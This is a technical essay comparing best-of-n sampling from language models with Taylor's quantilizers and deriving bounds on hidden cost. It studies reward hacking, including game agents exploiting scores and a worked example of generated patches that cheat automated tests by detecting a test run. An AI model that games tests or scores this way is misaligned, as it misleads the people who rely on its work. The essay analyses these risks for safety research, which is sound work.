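# Best-of-n selection as an approximate quantilizer, and where the analogy fails

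## Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling and the bound on expected cost

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get better output from a language model. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second program scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer is a decision rule from theoretical work on AI safety. It starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, keeps the top-scoring fraction and picks from that fraction at random. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in the 2015 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. Taylor also proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do when the score leaves out something important. Best-of-n is similar enough that some people treat it as a rough practical version of a quantilizer, which raises the question of whether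 Taylor's limit also applies to it.

### Why maximizing a proxy score is risky

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy score, a measurable quantity that usually rises and falls with the real aim. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists cases in which the two diverged. A learning program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points steered in a small circle, hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and then fell over. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's paper, gives the more serious hypothetical example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

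A proxy can be accurate on ordinary cases and still fail in this way. Suppose a score overrates the actions people normally take by 1 point on average. All of this error could come from a single action that people take once in a million times and that the score overrates by a million points. Checking the score against ordinary behaviour would hardly ever reveal the error. But a maximizer picks the highest-scoring action, however rarely people take it, and an action overrated by a million points is likely to score highest.

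### The definition

Taylor's remedy is to limit how far a system may depart from ordinary behaviour. This requires a base distribution, which candidate actions come from before selection. It might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

Write B(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and U(a) for its proxy score. Line the actions up from the highest score to the lowest, in any order where scores tie, and go down the line until the base probabilities add up to q, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The q-quantilizer then chooses with these probabilities:

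- Q(a) = B(a)/q for each action that lies wholly inside the top fraction;
- the remaining probability for the action at the cut, if the cut falls partway through it;
- Q(a) = 0 for everything further down.

At q = 1 the rule reproduces the base distribution, which is pure imitation. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

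If ten actions have proxy scores of 1 through 10 and a base probability of 0.1 each, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks the actions scoring 9 and 10 half the time each. Its expected proxy score is 9.5, compared with 5.5 for the base distribution and 10 for a maximizer. With q = 0.25, the top quarter also includes half of the base probability of the action scoring 8, so the quantilizer picks the actions scoring 9 and 10 with probability 0.4 each and the action scoring 8 with probability 0.2.

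MIRI presents quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. An old objection to satisficing is that a satisficer could get a good enough result by building a maximizer and handing it the task. A quantilizer could do this too, but with a probability at most proportional to that action's probability under the base distribution.

### The bound on expected cost

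To derive the bound, suppose that every action a has a hidden cost c(a), a harm that the proxy score leaves out. The function c is unknown, and we assume only that it is never negative.

The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action a. It multiplies the probability of each action inside the top fraction by exactly 1/q and that of the action at the cutoff by at most 1/q, and it gives all other actions probability zero.

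Second, multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions. Because c(a) is never negative, the direction of the inequality survives:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_B[c]

The expected hidden cost of the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The derivation doesn't depend on what the cost is or how badly the designers specified the score.

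If the top-scoring action in the ten-action example has a hidden cost of 10 and the others have none, the expected cost is 1 under the base distribution, 5 under the 0.2-quantilizer, and 10 under a maximizer. The quantilizer's expected cost equals the bound, which is 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the action scoring 3 had the cost instead, the quantilizer would never incur it. The factor 1/q describes the worst case, in which all the harm comes from the actions that score highest on the proxy.

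### The converse and the optimality theorem

A rule that exceeds the cap on even one action loses the guarantee. Suppose a selection rule S has S(a*) > B(a*)/q for some action a*. Place a cost of 1/B(a*) on a* and zero on every other action. The base distribution then has an expected cost of 1, while S has an expected cost of S(a*)/B(a*), which is more than 1/q. In the example, a rule that picks the top action with probability 0.6 and the next one with probability 0.4 scores 9.6, slightly better than the quantilizer. But it picks the top action six times as often as the base distribution does, so with a cost of 10 on that action, its expected cost is 6, above the bound of 5.

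No such bound exists for a rule that ever chooses an action with zero probability under the base distribution, because that action's cost can be arbitrarily large without affecting the base's average cost. Carey points out that some rules that look cautious have this problem. One example is to add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the proxy score and then take the single action with the highest total. When the actions form a continuum, each action has base probability zero, so the rule's cost is unbounded.

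By the optimality theorem, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score among all rules that respect the cap S(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action. The quantilizer is defined to give the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Any other allocation leaves room at a higher-scoring action while assigning probability to a lower-scoring one, and moving probability from the lower to the higher cannot reduce the expected score.

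The theorem leaves the choice of q open. If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, the guaranteed true value of a q-quantilizer is its expected proxy score minus k/q. In the ten-action example with k = 1, and with costs in the same units as scores, the figures are these:

| q | Actions the rule can choose (by score) | Expected proxy score | Worst-case expected cost | Guaranteed value |
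|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Moderate selection gives the best guarantee here. Each halving of q doubles the worst-case cost but adds less to the score as the rule nears the top of the range. With a flatter score or a larger k, imitation would give the best guarantee.

All of this assumes that the hidden term is a cost. Suppose instead that the action scoring 3 has a hidden benefit of 100 and the action scoring 10 has a hidden cost of 90. The average hidden value is then +1 under the base distribution but −45 under the 0.2-quantilizer, which excludes the action with the benefit and keeps the one with the cost. For the general case, Carey found that quantilization gives the best guarantee when hidden harms are unbounded but hidden benefits are bounded. When harms are bounded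 and benefits are unbounded, either imitation or maximization gives a better guarantee. When both are unbounded, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged hopper earned its proxy score by leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human demonstrations that ranked in the top fraction by proxy score. In all three tasks, the maximizer got a high proxy score but a poor true result, and the quantilizers beat it. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better on the hopper task, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two. The theorem's guarantee covered only one task, a pinball game in which the hidden term was never positive, and quantilization did not do best on that task. The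 experiments are decent evidence against maximizing a bad score, but they provide little evidence of how tight the bound is in practice.

### From quantilizers to best-of-n

The definition of a quantilizer specifies the probabilities with which it should choose but not how to implement the choice, and MIRI's announcement gives no procedure for drawing from the top fraction. With a language model, one can do this by sampling, using the model's outputs for a prompt as the base distribution. One method is to draw a large number of outputs, find the score that separates the top fraction q from the rest, and then draw new outputs until one reaches that score, which takes 1/q draws on average. Another method, called top-k-of-n selection here, is to draw n outputs and return one at random from the k highest-scoring. As n grows with k/n fixed at q, the top fraction of the sample comes to match the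 top fraction of the base distribution, and the method approaches an exact q-quantilizer.

Best-of-n is the case k = 1. It draws n outputs independently from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The large-sample argument does not apply, because the selected group contains only one output however large n becomes.

Best-of-n is also the version in everyday use. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) both describe it as widely used at inference, when a model is answering requests. The second paper makes n adjustable. The system draws one batch of answers and draws another only if the best score so far is below a threshold, which is lower when the server is slow. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained on people's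 comparisons of answers to predict which ones they would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of such methods, notes that best-of-n needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but warns that a larger n may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

Best-of-n is also used in training. According to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), Meta's developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on outputs selected by best-of-n, and later work has trained models to reproduce the best-of-n distribution in a single draw. In a recent example from recommender systems, *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a teacher model writes several chains of reasoning for each training example, and a frozen scorer measures how much each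 chain helps to predict the item the user chose. The best chain enters the training set only if it improves on a prediction made without reasoning. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks can make best-of-n less effective at large n, and proposes training the model for best-of-n by directly optimizing the best score among several samples.

### Rank, maximum density ratio and KL divergence

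Quantilizers and best-of-n can be compared by the rank of the outputs they return. An output's rank is the share of the base distribution with a lower proxy score, from 0 to 1. Rank is a better scale than raw score because a reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. Jacobson and colleagues convert their rewards to this scale so that the same settings work across tasks. Ignoring ties, a single draw from the base distribution is equally likely to have any rank, while a q-quantilizer returns an output whose rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 − q and 1.

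Best-of-n returns the highest of n such ranks. The chance that all n draws fall at or below rank t is tⁿ. For n = 10 and t = 0.9 that is about 0.35, so best-of-10 returns something outside the top tenth roughly one time in three, which a 0.1-quantilizer never does. The average rank is about 0.91 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for the quantilizer. Because the two rules have different distributions, the bound for one does not automatically apply to the other.

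The bound depends on the maximum density ratio, max S(a)/B(a), which is the largest factor by which a selection rule raises the probability of any output above its base probability. The derivation and the converse together show that this ratio is exactly the worst-case multiplier on expected hidden cost. The ratio is 1/q for a q-quantilizer, or less if the top output alone has a base probability above q. It would be enormous for a rule that always returned the same long answer, because a language model gives any particular long answer a tiny probability.

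Language model researchers more often report the KL divergence, an average measure of how far the selected distribution has moved from the base. It is the expected value of log(S(a)/B(a)) when a is drawn from the selected distribution, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the maximum density ratio. For a 0.1-quantilizer where no action straddles the cutoff, both equal log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

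For best-of-n, many papers state the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats at n = 10. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws rarely include a repeat, which is usually true for long answers and modest n.

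A small KL divergence does not guarantee a low expected cost. Suppose a base distribution produces a disastrous output once in a million draws, and a selection rule produces it once in a hundred, leaving the relative frequencies of all other outputs unchanged. The divergence is about 0.08 nats, far below the quantilizer's 2.3. If all the hidden cost lies in that one output, the expected cost has risen ten thousandfold. The divergence can stay small because it is an average and the output is still rare, whereas the maximum density ratio must be at least 10,000.

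To check whether best-of-n also keeps the expected hidden cost within n times that of the base distribution, we need to find its maximum density ratio. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has a ratio of at most n because its definition caps the ratio for each output. Best-of-n has no such cap in its definition, and it simply maximizes over the outputs it draws.

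## The view that best-of-n keeps the guarantee

The number of draws in best-of-n already limits how much more likely an output can become, so the definition needs no separate cap. The system can return only outputs that the model produces, and a rare output is at most n times as likely to appear in n draws as in one. On this view, best-of-n has the same worst-case multiplier as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so anyone who trusts the base distribution can use the simpler method and keep the guarantee.

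The view comes mostly from informal discussion. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Some of the forum's commenters think that anyone with a language model can build one now. One describes drawing outputs until one clears a score threshold, then says that taking the best of N samples is simpler and "almost as good". Another suggests drawing N samples from a model that has had no reinforcement learning and picking at random from the top 1/N of them. The top 1/N of N samples is a single output, so this is also best-of-n. The second commenter remembered that the approximation had good guarantees, but not how good they were.

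*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) likewise treats drawing 1/q samples and returning the top one as the naive way to build a quantilizer. Jermyn argues that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than the underlying model, and that the extra sampling takes a lot of compute for the benefit it gives. But these objections apply to quantilizers in general and give no reason to think best-of-n is worse than an exact quantilizer.

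### Proof by counting draws

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the draws and Y the output that best-of-n returns. Since Y is one of the draws, its hidden cost c(Y) is one of the terms in the sum c(X₁) + … + c(Xₙ). None of the other terms is negative, so c(Y) is at most the whole sum. Each draw has the base distribution, so each term has expected value E_B[c], and therefore

E[c(Y)] ≤ E[c(X₁)] + … + E[c(Xₙ)] = n·E_B[c]

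The argument does not use the proxy score, so the bound holds for any scorer. This includes a reward model full of errors, and even an adversarial scorer that has access to the hidden costs and always picks the most harmful output in the batch.

The hostile scorer also shows that the factor n cannot be lowered in general. Suppose a fraction p of outputs each do harm H and the rest do none. The hostile scorer selects a harmful output whenever the batch contains one, so the expected harm is H·(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ), and the bound is nHp. When p is one in a million and n is 100, the two differ by about 0.005%.

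If we set the cost to 1 for every disastrous output and 0 for the rest, the bound means that best-of-n returns a disaster at most n times as often as the base distribution does. If the model produces a disaster once in a million draws, best-of-100 returns one at most once in 10,000 uses. The selection rule in the previous section raised the probability of such an output to one in a hundred, which best-of-n cannot do with fewer than 10,000 draws.

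Top-k-of-n selection, which picks at random from the k highest-scoring of n draws, has a similar bound. The expected cost of the pick is the average cost of those k draws, which is at most 1/k of the total cost of all n draws, so the multiplier is at most n/k. Picking at random from the best 10 of 1,000 draws has a multiplier of at most 100, the same bound as best-of-100.

Sriraman and Block also use this bound, in published work, to analyze how often a reward model and the true preferences disagree about which of two answers is better. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, so the average disagreement affecting its outputs is at most n times the average for the base model's outputs. This is the same argument as Taylor's, with scoring errors as the hidden cost.

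### Proof by rank

The counting proof limits the total cost but does not show which outputs become more likely, which we can work out using ranks. Best-of-n returns an output of rank u or lower with probability uⁿ, as the previous section showed, and Beirami and colleagues derive its distribution from the same formula. Differentiating gives a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The base distribution has density 1 at every rank, so this is also the density ratio. It rises from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to its maximum of n at the top.

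For n = 100, an output at the very top becomes 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and an output at the lower edge of the top 1% becomes 37 times as likely. An output at a rank of about 0.955 stays equally likely, and outputs below that rank become less likely.

A real language model has separate outputs with their own probabilities, and the bound holds there as well. Assume that no two outputs have the same score. Let b be the total base probability of the outputs that score below y, and let a be b plus the probability of y itself. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y, which has probability aⁿ − bⁿ. This factors as

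aⁿ − bⁿ = (a − b)·(aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹)

The first factor is the base probability of y. The second is a sum of n terms, none above 1, so the probability that best-of-n selects y is at most n times its base probability.

If the top-scoring output has base probability p, the ratio is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p, which can be well below n when p is large. In the ten-action example from the previous section, best-of-10 picks the top action 65% of the time, 6.5 times its base probability, while a 0.1-quantilizer picks it every time. If that action has a hidden cost of 10 and the others have none, the expected cost is 6.5 for best-of-10 and 10 for the quantilizer.

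One LessWrong commenter went further and said that only a quantilizer can keep the expected cost within N times the base cost for every goal. Best-of-n is a counterexample. Taylor proved only that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score among the rules that keep the bound. On the ten actions, best-of-5 and the 0.2-quantilizer both stay within five times the base cost, but the quantilizer has a higher expected score, 9.5 compared with 8.8.

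*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* shows that best-of-n is essentially optimal by a different standard, the trade-off between win rate (how often a selection rule's outputs beat those of the base model) and KL divergence from the base model. Best-of-n is also essentially equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, once the reward is transformed in a particular way. That kind of training multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential function of its reward. The factor uⁿ⁻¹ in the rank formula is the exponential of (n − 1)·log u, so best-of-n gives the distribution that such training would aim for if the reward were the logarithm of the rank.

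The transformation matters for safety because a rank cannot exceed 1, which keeps the density ratio at or below n. An untransformed reward has no such ceiling, so an output with an extremely high score can become vastly more likely. The trade-off result alone does not limit harm, because it concerns only the KL divergence.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs need the hidden cost to be non-negative. They do not need it to have an upper limit, although a reply to Jermyn's essay said that the guarantee disappears without one, and Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. A single output can be arbitrarily harmful as long as the average cost under the base distribution is finite, because that average already includes the harmful output. The main difficulty is knowing the average, since a bound of n times the average is of little use if the average is infinite or nobody can estimate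 it.

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Carey extended Taylor's theorem to cases where outputs can have hidden benefits up to some limit, and the same reasoning works for best-of-n. Suppose the base distribution's expected hidden loss, after subtracting hidden benefits, is at most k, and no output has a hidden benefit above b. Adding b to every output's loss makes all the losses non-negative and their expected value under the base distribution at most k + b. The expected value under best-of-n is then at most n(k + b), and subtracting b gives a limit of nk + (n − 1)b on the original expected loss. With n = 100, each unit of possible benefit raises this limit by 99 units.

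Each draw must also follow the base distribution. The draws don't have to be independent when n is fixed, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated. Outputs generated from a shared random seed still qualify if each one, taken alone, follows the base distribution. Draws generated in response to earlier draws usually don't qualify, and the section on repeated selection covers them.

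Changing the prompt or the sampling settings changes the base distribution. Jermyn considers getting stronger answers by asking the model to write as an "extremely capable" person. The expected cost of best-of-n is then at most n times the expected cost of an answer to that prompt, which may be higher than that of an answer to the original prompt.

Finally, n must be fixed in advance. A system that kept drawing until it found a harmful output would always return one, however rare harmful outputs were.

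### When the number of draws varies

Many practical systems stop drawing once they have a good enough answer. For these the average number of draws takes the place of n, as long as the draws are independent and the system decides whether to stop using only what it has drawn so far. The result that gives us this is Wald's identity. If K is the number of draws and has a finite average, then

E[c(X₁) + … + c(X_K)] = E[K]·E_B[c]

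The returned output is one of the K draws, so its expected cost is at most E[K]·E_B[c].

The identity holds because each draw's expected contribution to the total is the probability of reaching that draw times E_B[c]. The tenth draw, for example, contributes only if the system did not stop during the first nine, and that depends only on those nine, which are independent of the tenth. The probabilities of reaching each draw add up to E[K].

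In the textbook version of the identity, the quantities being summed also determine when to stop. Here we sum hidden costs, which the system cannot see, but it stops based on scores. *Efficient sampling of the unlabeled structure of uniform random mappings and surjections* (2026), a paper on generating random mathematical structures, differs from the textbook version in the same way in its running-time analysis. It shows that the identity still holds if each summed quantity is a function of the draw, which is true of hidden cost.

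Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove a closely related result for data compression. They study procedures that draw repeatedly from one distribution, stop at some point and return the last draw, so that the result follows a different distribution. The average number of draws must be at least the maximum density ratio between the two distributions. This limits the speed of compression, but it also limits harm, because a system that averages 20 draws cannot make any output more than 20 times as likely as it was under the original distribution. The counting argument extends this limit to systems that can return an earlier draw.

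The most important case is rejection sampling, the previous section's method of drawing outputs until one reaches the score that marks off the top fraction q. This takes 1/q draws on average. The accepted output follows the base distribution restricted to acceptable outputs. *Exact simulation of the first passage time through a given level* (2021) sets out this basic property and uses the method to simulate random processes. If no outputs tie at the threshold, the method is an exact q-quantilizer. By Wald's identity, its expected cost is then at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is Taylor's bound.

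The best argument for the view is that one theorem covers both rules. It says that the expected hidden cost is at most the average number of draws times the base cost. The number of draws is always n for best-of-n and averages 1/q for a quantilizer built by rejection sampling. Goc and Flamich's theorem also implies that any procedure of the kind they study needs at least 1/q draws on average to reproduce a quantilizer whose maximum density ratio is 1/q.

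A developer has to estimate the threshold, and this can raise the multiplier. Suppose the developer draws m outputs, takes the k-th highest score as the threshold, and then draws new outputs until one beats it. With continuous scores, the multiplier equals the average number of new draws, which is m/(k − 1). Using the 10th-highest score out of 1,000 therefore gives a multiplier of 111 instead of the intended 100. Using the highest score gives an infinite average, because that score is occasionally so high that beating it takes an enormous number of draws. Returning one of the 10 best of the original 1,000 outputs, chosen at random, keeps the multiplier at 100 or less.

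The bound also has to be applied prompt by prompt, because averages across prompts can understate the possible cost. The adaptive system of Jacobson and colleagues uses more draws on some prompts than on others. Suppose half the prompts take 1 draw and have no hidden cost, while the other half take 19 draws and have a base cost of 2. The average number of draws is 10 and the average base cost is 1, which multiply to 10, but the expected cost can reach 19 because the extra draws go to the prompts where harm is possible. Discarded draws count too, so a fixed plan to run best-of-10 five times and keep one result has a multiplier of up to 50.

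### Whether a single extreme draw is riskier

Someone could accept the bound and still prefer the quantilizer, because it picks at random from a top-scoring group, while best-of-n returns its highest-scoring sample. They might worry that this sample is the most likely to exploit the scorer.

But best-of-n returns the most extreme output in a sample of n, and the sample may contain nothing very extreme. Take any top slice of the base distribution, containing a fraction e of it. Best-of-n returns something from the slice unless all n draws miss it, so it does so with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 1/n does so with probability ne, or with certainty if ne is more than 1. The first probability is never larger than the second, because the chance that at least one of n draws hits the slice cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. These are the figures for n = 100:

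| Top slice of the base distribution | Best-of-100 | 1% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.995% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 50% |
| 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% | 87% | 100% |

Best-of-100 and the 1% quantilizer return the most extreme outputs with almost the same probability. They differ on lower-ranked outputs, because about 37% of the time none of the 100 draws comes from the top 1% and best-of-100 has to return something lower. Ignoring ties, the average output of best-of-n ranks 1/(n + 1) of the way down from the top, and the quantilizer's ranks 1/(2n) of the way down, so the quantilizer's output is typically more extreme.

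Larger samples bring the method closer to an exact quantilizer. If we return one of the 10 best of 1,000 draws, the result falls outside the top 1% of the base distribution about 12% of the time. With the 100 best of 10,000 draws, this drops to about 4%. Sriraman and Block show that the method's win rate against the base model, as judged by the reward model, is at most 1/N below that of the exact quantilizer, where N is the number of draws. The worst-case multiplier stays at 100, so a developer who moves from best-of-100 to one of these methods uses more computation and gets higher proxy scores, but no tighter limit on harm.

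The comparison uses q = 1/n because this gives both rules the same cap. The quantilizer selects more strongly at that setting, and the next section compares the two at equal strength.

### A patch that cheats its tests

Suppose a language model writes patches for a software bug, and automated tests score them. One patch in 1,000 cheats, for example by detecting that a test is running and returning the expected answer. The cheating patches get the highest scores because they pass every test, while honest patches usually fail one or two.

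A developer who uses the model's first patch gets a cheat 0.1% of the time. With best-of-100, the developer gets a cheat whenever at least one of the 100 patches is one, which happens 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of the time. A 1% quantilizer picks at random from the top 1% of patches, a tenth of which are cheats, so it returns a cheat 10% of the time. Both rules make cheating about 100 times as common, and best-of-100 is slightly safer. If each cheat that reaches users costs $1,000, the expected cost per bug is $1 for the base model, about $95 for best-of-100 and $100 for the quantilizer.

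The order can change when the cheats are not at the very top. Suppose the tests also reward clean code, so that 2% of patches are honest and score higher than any cheat, and the cheats come immediately below them. The 1% quantilizer then never returns a cheat. Best-of-100 returns one when the batch contains a cheat and none of those honest patches, which happens 1.3% of the time. That is well within the limit of 10%, but 13 times the base rate.

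With tests that report only pass or fail, best-of-n and a quantilizer can behave almost identically. If 20% of patches pass honestly and the scorer breaks ties at random, both nearly always return a random passing patch, which is a cheat about one time in 200.

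## The view that best-of-n is a maximizer on a sample budget

A developer who raises n from 100 to 10,000 to get better answers also raises the worst-case multiplier from 100 to 10,000, because n sets both the compute budget and the safety limit. People who call best-of-n a maximizer can accept every proof in the previous section and still object to this. In their view, best-of-n is a search for the highest-scoring answer the model can produce, limited only by the number of samples, so the guarantee is useful only while large batches are too expensive.

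With unlimited samples, best-of-n is a maximizer. If the top-scoring output has base probability p, the chance of returning it approaches 1 as n grows, so its density ratio approaches 1/p. The base model then restricts the search very little. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model normally gives every finite text a positive probability, so an output can be possible under the model but too unlikely to sample in practice. Whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

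Tests at a small n provide little evidence about how best-of-n behaves at a larger n. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that a scoring defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking can shift the average quality of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the quality range. For a defect in the top millionth, this bound is 0.01% at n = 100, which no ordinary test would detect, and 63% at n = 1,000,000. They also note that at n = 64, about half of the returned outputs come from the top 1%. Most benchmarks for reward models average over all outputs, so they mainly measure accuracy on outputs that best-of-n seldom returns.

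Best-of-n would be defensible if the developer chose n for safety and then left it alone, but n tends to change for other reasons. Cheaper hardware makes larger batches affordable. The adaptive system of Jacobson and colleagues accepts lower scores when the server is slow, so the multiplier falls under heavy load and rises again when the load is light, although the load is unrelated to how harmful the outputs might be.

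### How top-k-of-n selection separates compute from risk

In top-k-of-n selection, the developer sets both n and k. The counting argument in the previous section showed that the multiplier is at most n/k, and a calculation by rank shows that it is exactly n/k when scores are continuous.

Take one of the n draws and suppose it has rank u. It is among the k best only if at most k − 1 of the other n − 1 draws score higher, and the rule then picks it with probability 1/k. Any of the n draws could be the one returned, so the density ratio at rank u is

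(n/k) · P(at most k − 1 of the other n − 1 draws rank above u)

At the top of the ranking, no other draw can score higher, so the probability is 1 and the ratio is n/k. When k = 1, the probability is uⁿ⁻¹, which gives the best-of-n density n·uⁿ⁻¹.

Now let n grow while k/n stays at some fraction q. The share of draws above rank u settles at 1 − u. If that is less than q, the probability in the formula approaches 1 and the ratio approaches 1/q. If it is more than q, both approach 0. This is a q-quantilizer. With k held at 1, the peak of the density instead grows taller and narrower without limit. These are the density ratios at several ranks:

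| Rule | Rank 0.98 | Rank 0.99 | Rank 0.995 | Rank 0.9999 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 14 | 37 | 61 | 99 | 100 |
| Random pick from top 10 of 1,000 | 0.5 | 46 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Random pick from top 100 of 10,000 | 0 | 49 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best of 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,679 | 10,000 |

The last two rules draw the same number of samples from the same model and use the same scorer, but one is nearly a 1% quantilizer, while the other almost never returns anything outside the top 0.1%.

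In the example of the patches that cheat their tests, one patch in 1,000 cheats, and the cheats get the highest scores. A developer with more computing power could spend it on either rule:

| Patches drawn | Best-of-n returns a cheat | Random pick from the top 1% of draws returns a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10% |

With 10,000 draws, the batch contains about ten cheats. Best-of-n returns one of them unless the batch has none, which happens about once in 22,000 batches. The top-1% rule picks at random from 100 patches, about ten of which are cheats. At $1,000 for each cheat that reaches users, the expected cost per bug is close to $1,000 for best-of-10,000 and $100 for the top-1% rule. The bound on best-of-n still holds at this size, but it is uninformative because 10,000 times 0.1% is more than 100%.

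For the top-1% rule, extra draws only make the cutoff more precise. A developer who wants much higher scores has to lower q, which raises the multiplier just as a larger n does in best-of-n. The temptation to select harder therefore remains, but someone has to decide to lower q, whereas n rises whenever sampling gets cheaper.

### Sriraman and Block's theory of win rate

Sriraman and Block arrive at the same remedy from the statistical question of how close a selection rule using a scorer with errors can come to the performance of some better policy. They judge a rule by its win rate against the base model under true preferences, with ties counting half. The rule's regret is a comparison policy's win rate minus the rule's own.

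The answer depends on two quantities. The pairwise error ε is how often the scorer and the true preferences disagree about which of two base outputs is better. The comparison policy may give some outputs more than M times their base probability, and the excess E(M) is the total probability above that level. No rule with a multiplier of M can reproduce this part of the policy.

For best-of-n they prove that, up to a constant factor,

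regret ≤ n·ε·log(1/ε) + E(n/log(1/ε))

As n grows, the batch is more likely to contain an output that the scorer overrates, so the error term, n·ε·log(1/ε), increases. The batch is also more likely to contain the kind of output the comparison policy would choose, so the excess term shrinks.

Suppose that ε is one in a million and that the comparison policy picks at random from the truly best 1% of outputs. Ignoring the constant factor, the error term at n = 100 is 0.001 but the excess term is 0.93, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. At n = 1,400 the excess term is zero and the error term is 0.02, which is a strong guarantee. At n = 100,000 the error term is 1.4, so the bound guarantees nothing, because a win rate cannot exceed 1.

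The proof compares best-of-n with a second selector that uses the same n draws to approximate the comparison policy, with that policy's density ratio capped at M. The chance that the second selector fails to find a suitable draw falls like e^(−n/M), so choosing M = n/log(1/ε) makes it about ε. On any batch, best-of-n returns an output that the scorer rates at least as highly as the second selector's choice. The remaining error is the gap between the scorer's ratings and the true values, which the density-ratio bound limits to n·ε for best-of-n.

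Sriraman and Block also show that no other selection rule can do much better than best-of-n. For any rule that draws from the base model and uses the scorer, they construct a case in which the regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M·ε + E(M) over all M. In that case, true preferences favour a small set of outputs whose scores do not distinguish them from the rest, so a rule can favour the set only by luck. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. Even with a perfect scorer, a rule needs on the order of M draws to match a policy confined to the best 1/M of outputs.

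This is a good defence of best-of-n as a way to produce answers that people prefer. It doesn't help much with hidden cost, because a disastrous answer is one loss in a win rate, the same as a slightly worse answer. Sriraman and Block say this is why their conclusion is more favourable than that of Huang and colleagues, whose earlier theory measured expected reward. A small set of outputs with extreme rewards can dominate an average while hardly affecting a win rate. The result also requires a well-chosen n, and the right choice depends on ε and on the comparison policy, which a developer rarely knows.

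Their second rule addresses the danger of too large an n. It maximizes the expected proxy score minus a penalty for excess probability:

expected score − R · Σ max(0, S(a) − M·B(a))

S(a) and B(a) are the selected and base probabilities of output a, and scores range from 0 to R. The cap is S(a) ≤ M·B(a). Moving a unit of probability from an output above its cap to one below its cap reduces the penalty by R and the expected score by at most R, so some optimal rule never exceeds the cap. The problem is then to maximize the expected score under this cap. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that the solution is to sample from the top 1/M of the base distribution, ranked by score.

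The rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block seem to have reached it independently, since their reference list does not include Taylor. They call it a regularized version of best-of-n and implement it as top-k-of-n selection with k = n/M, rounded up. A weaker penalty than R can give a more complicated rule.

For this method, again up to a constant factor, they prove that

regret ≤ E(M) + M·ε + 1/n

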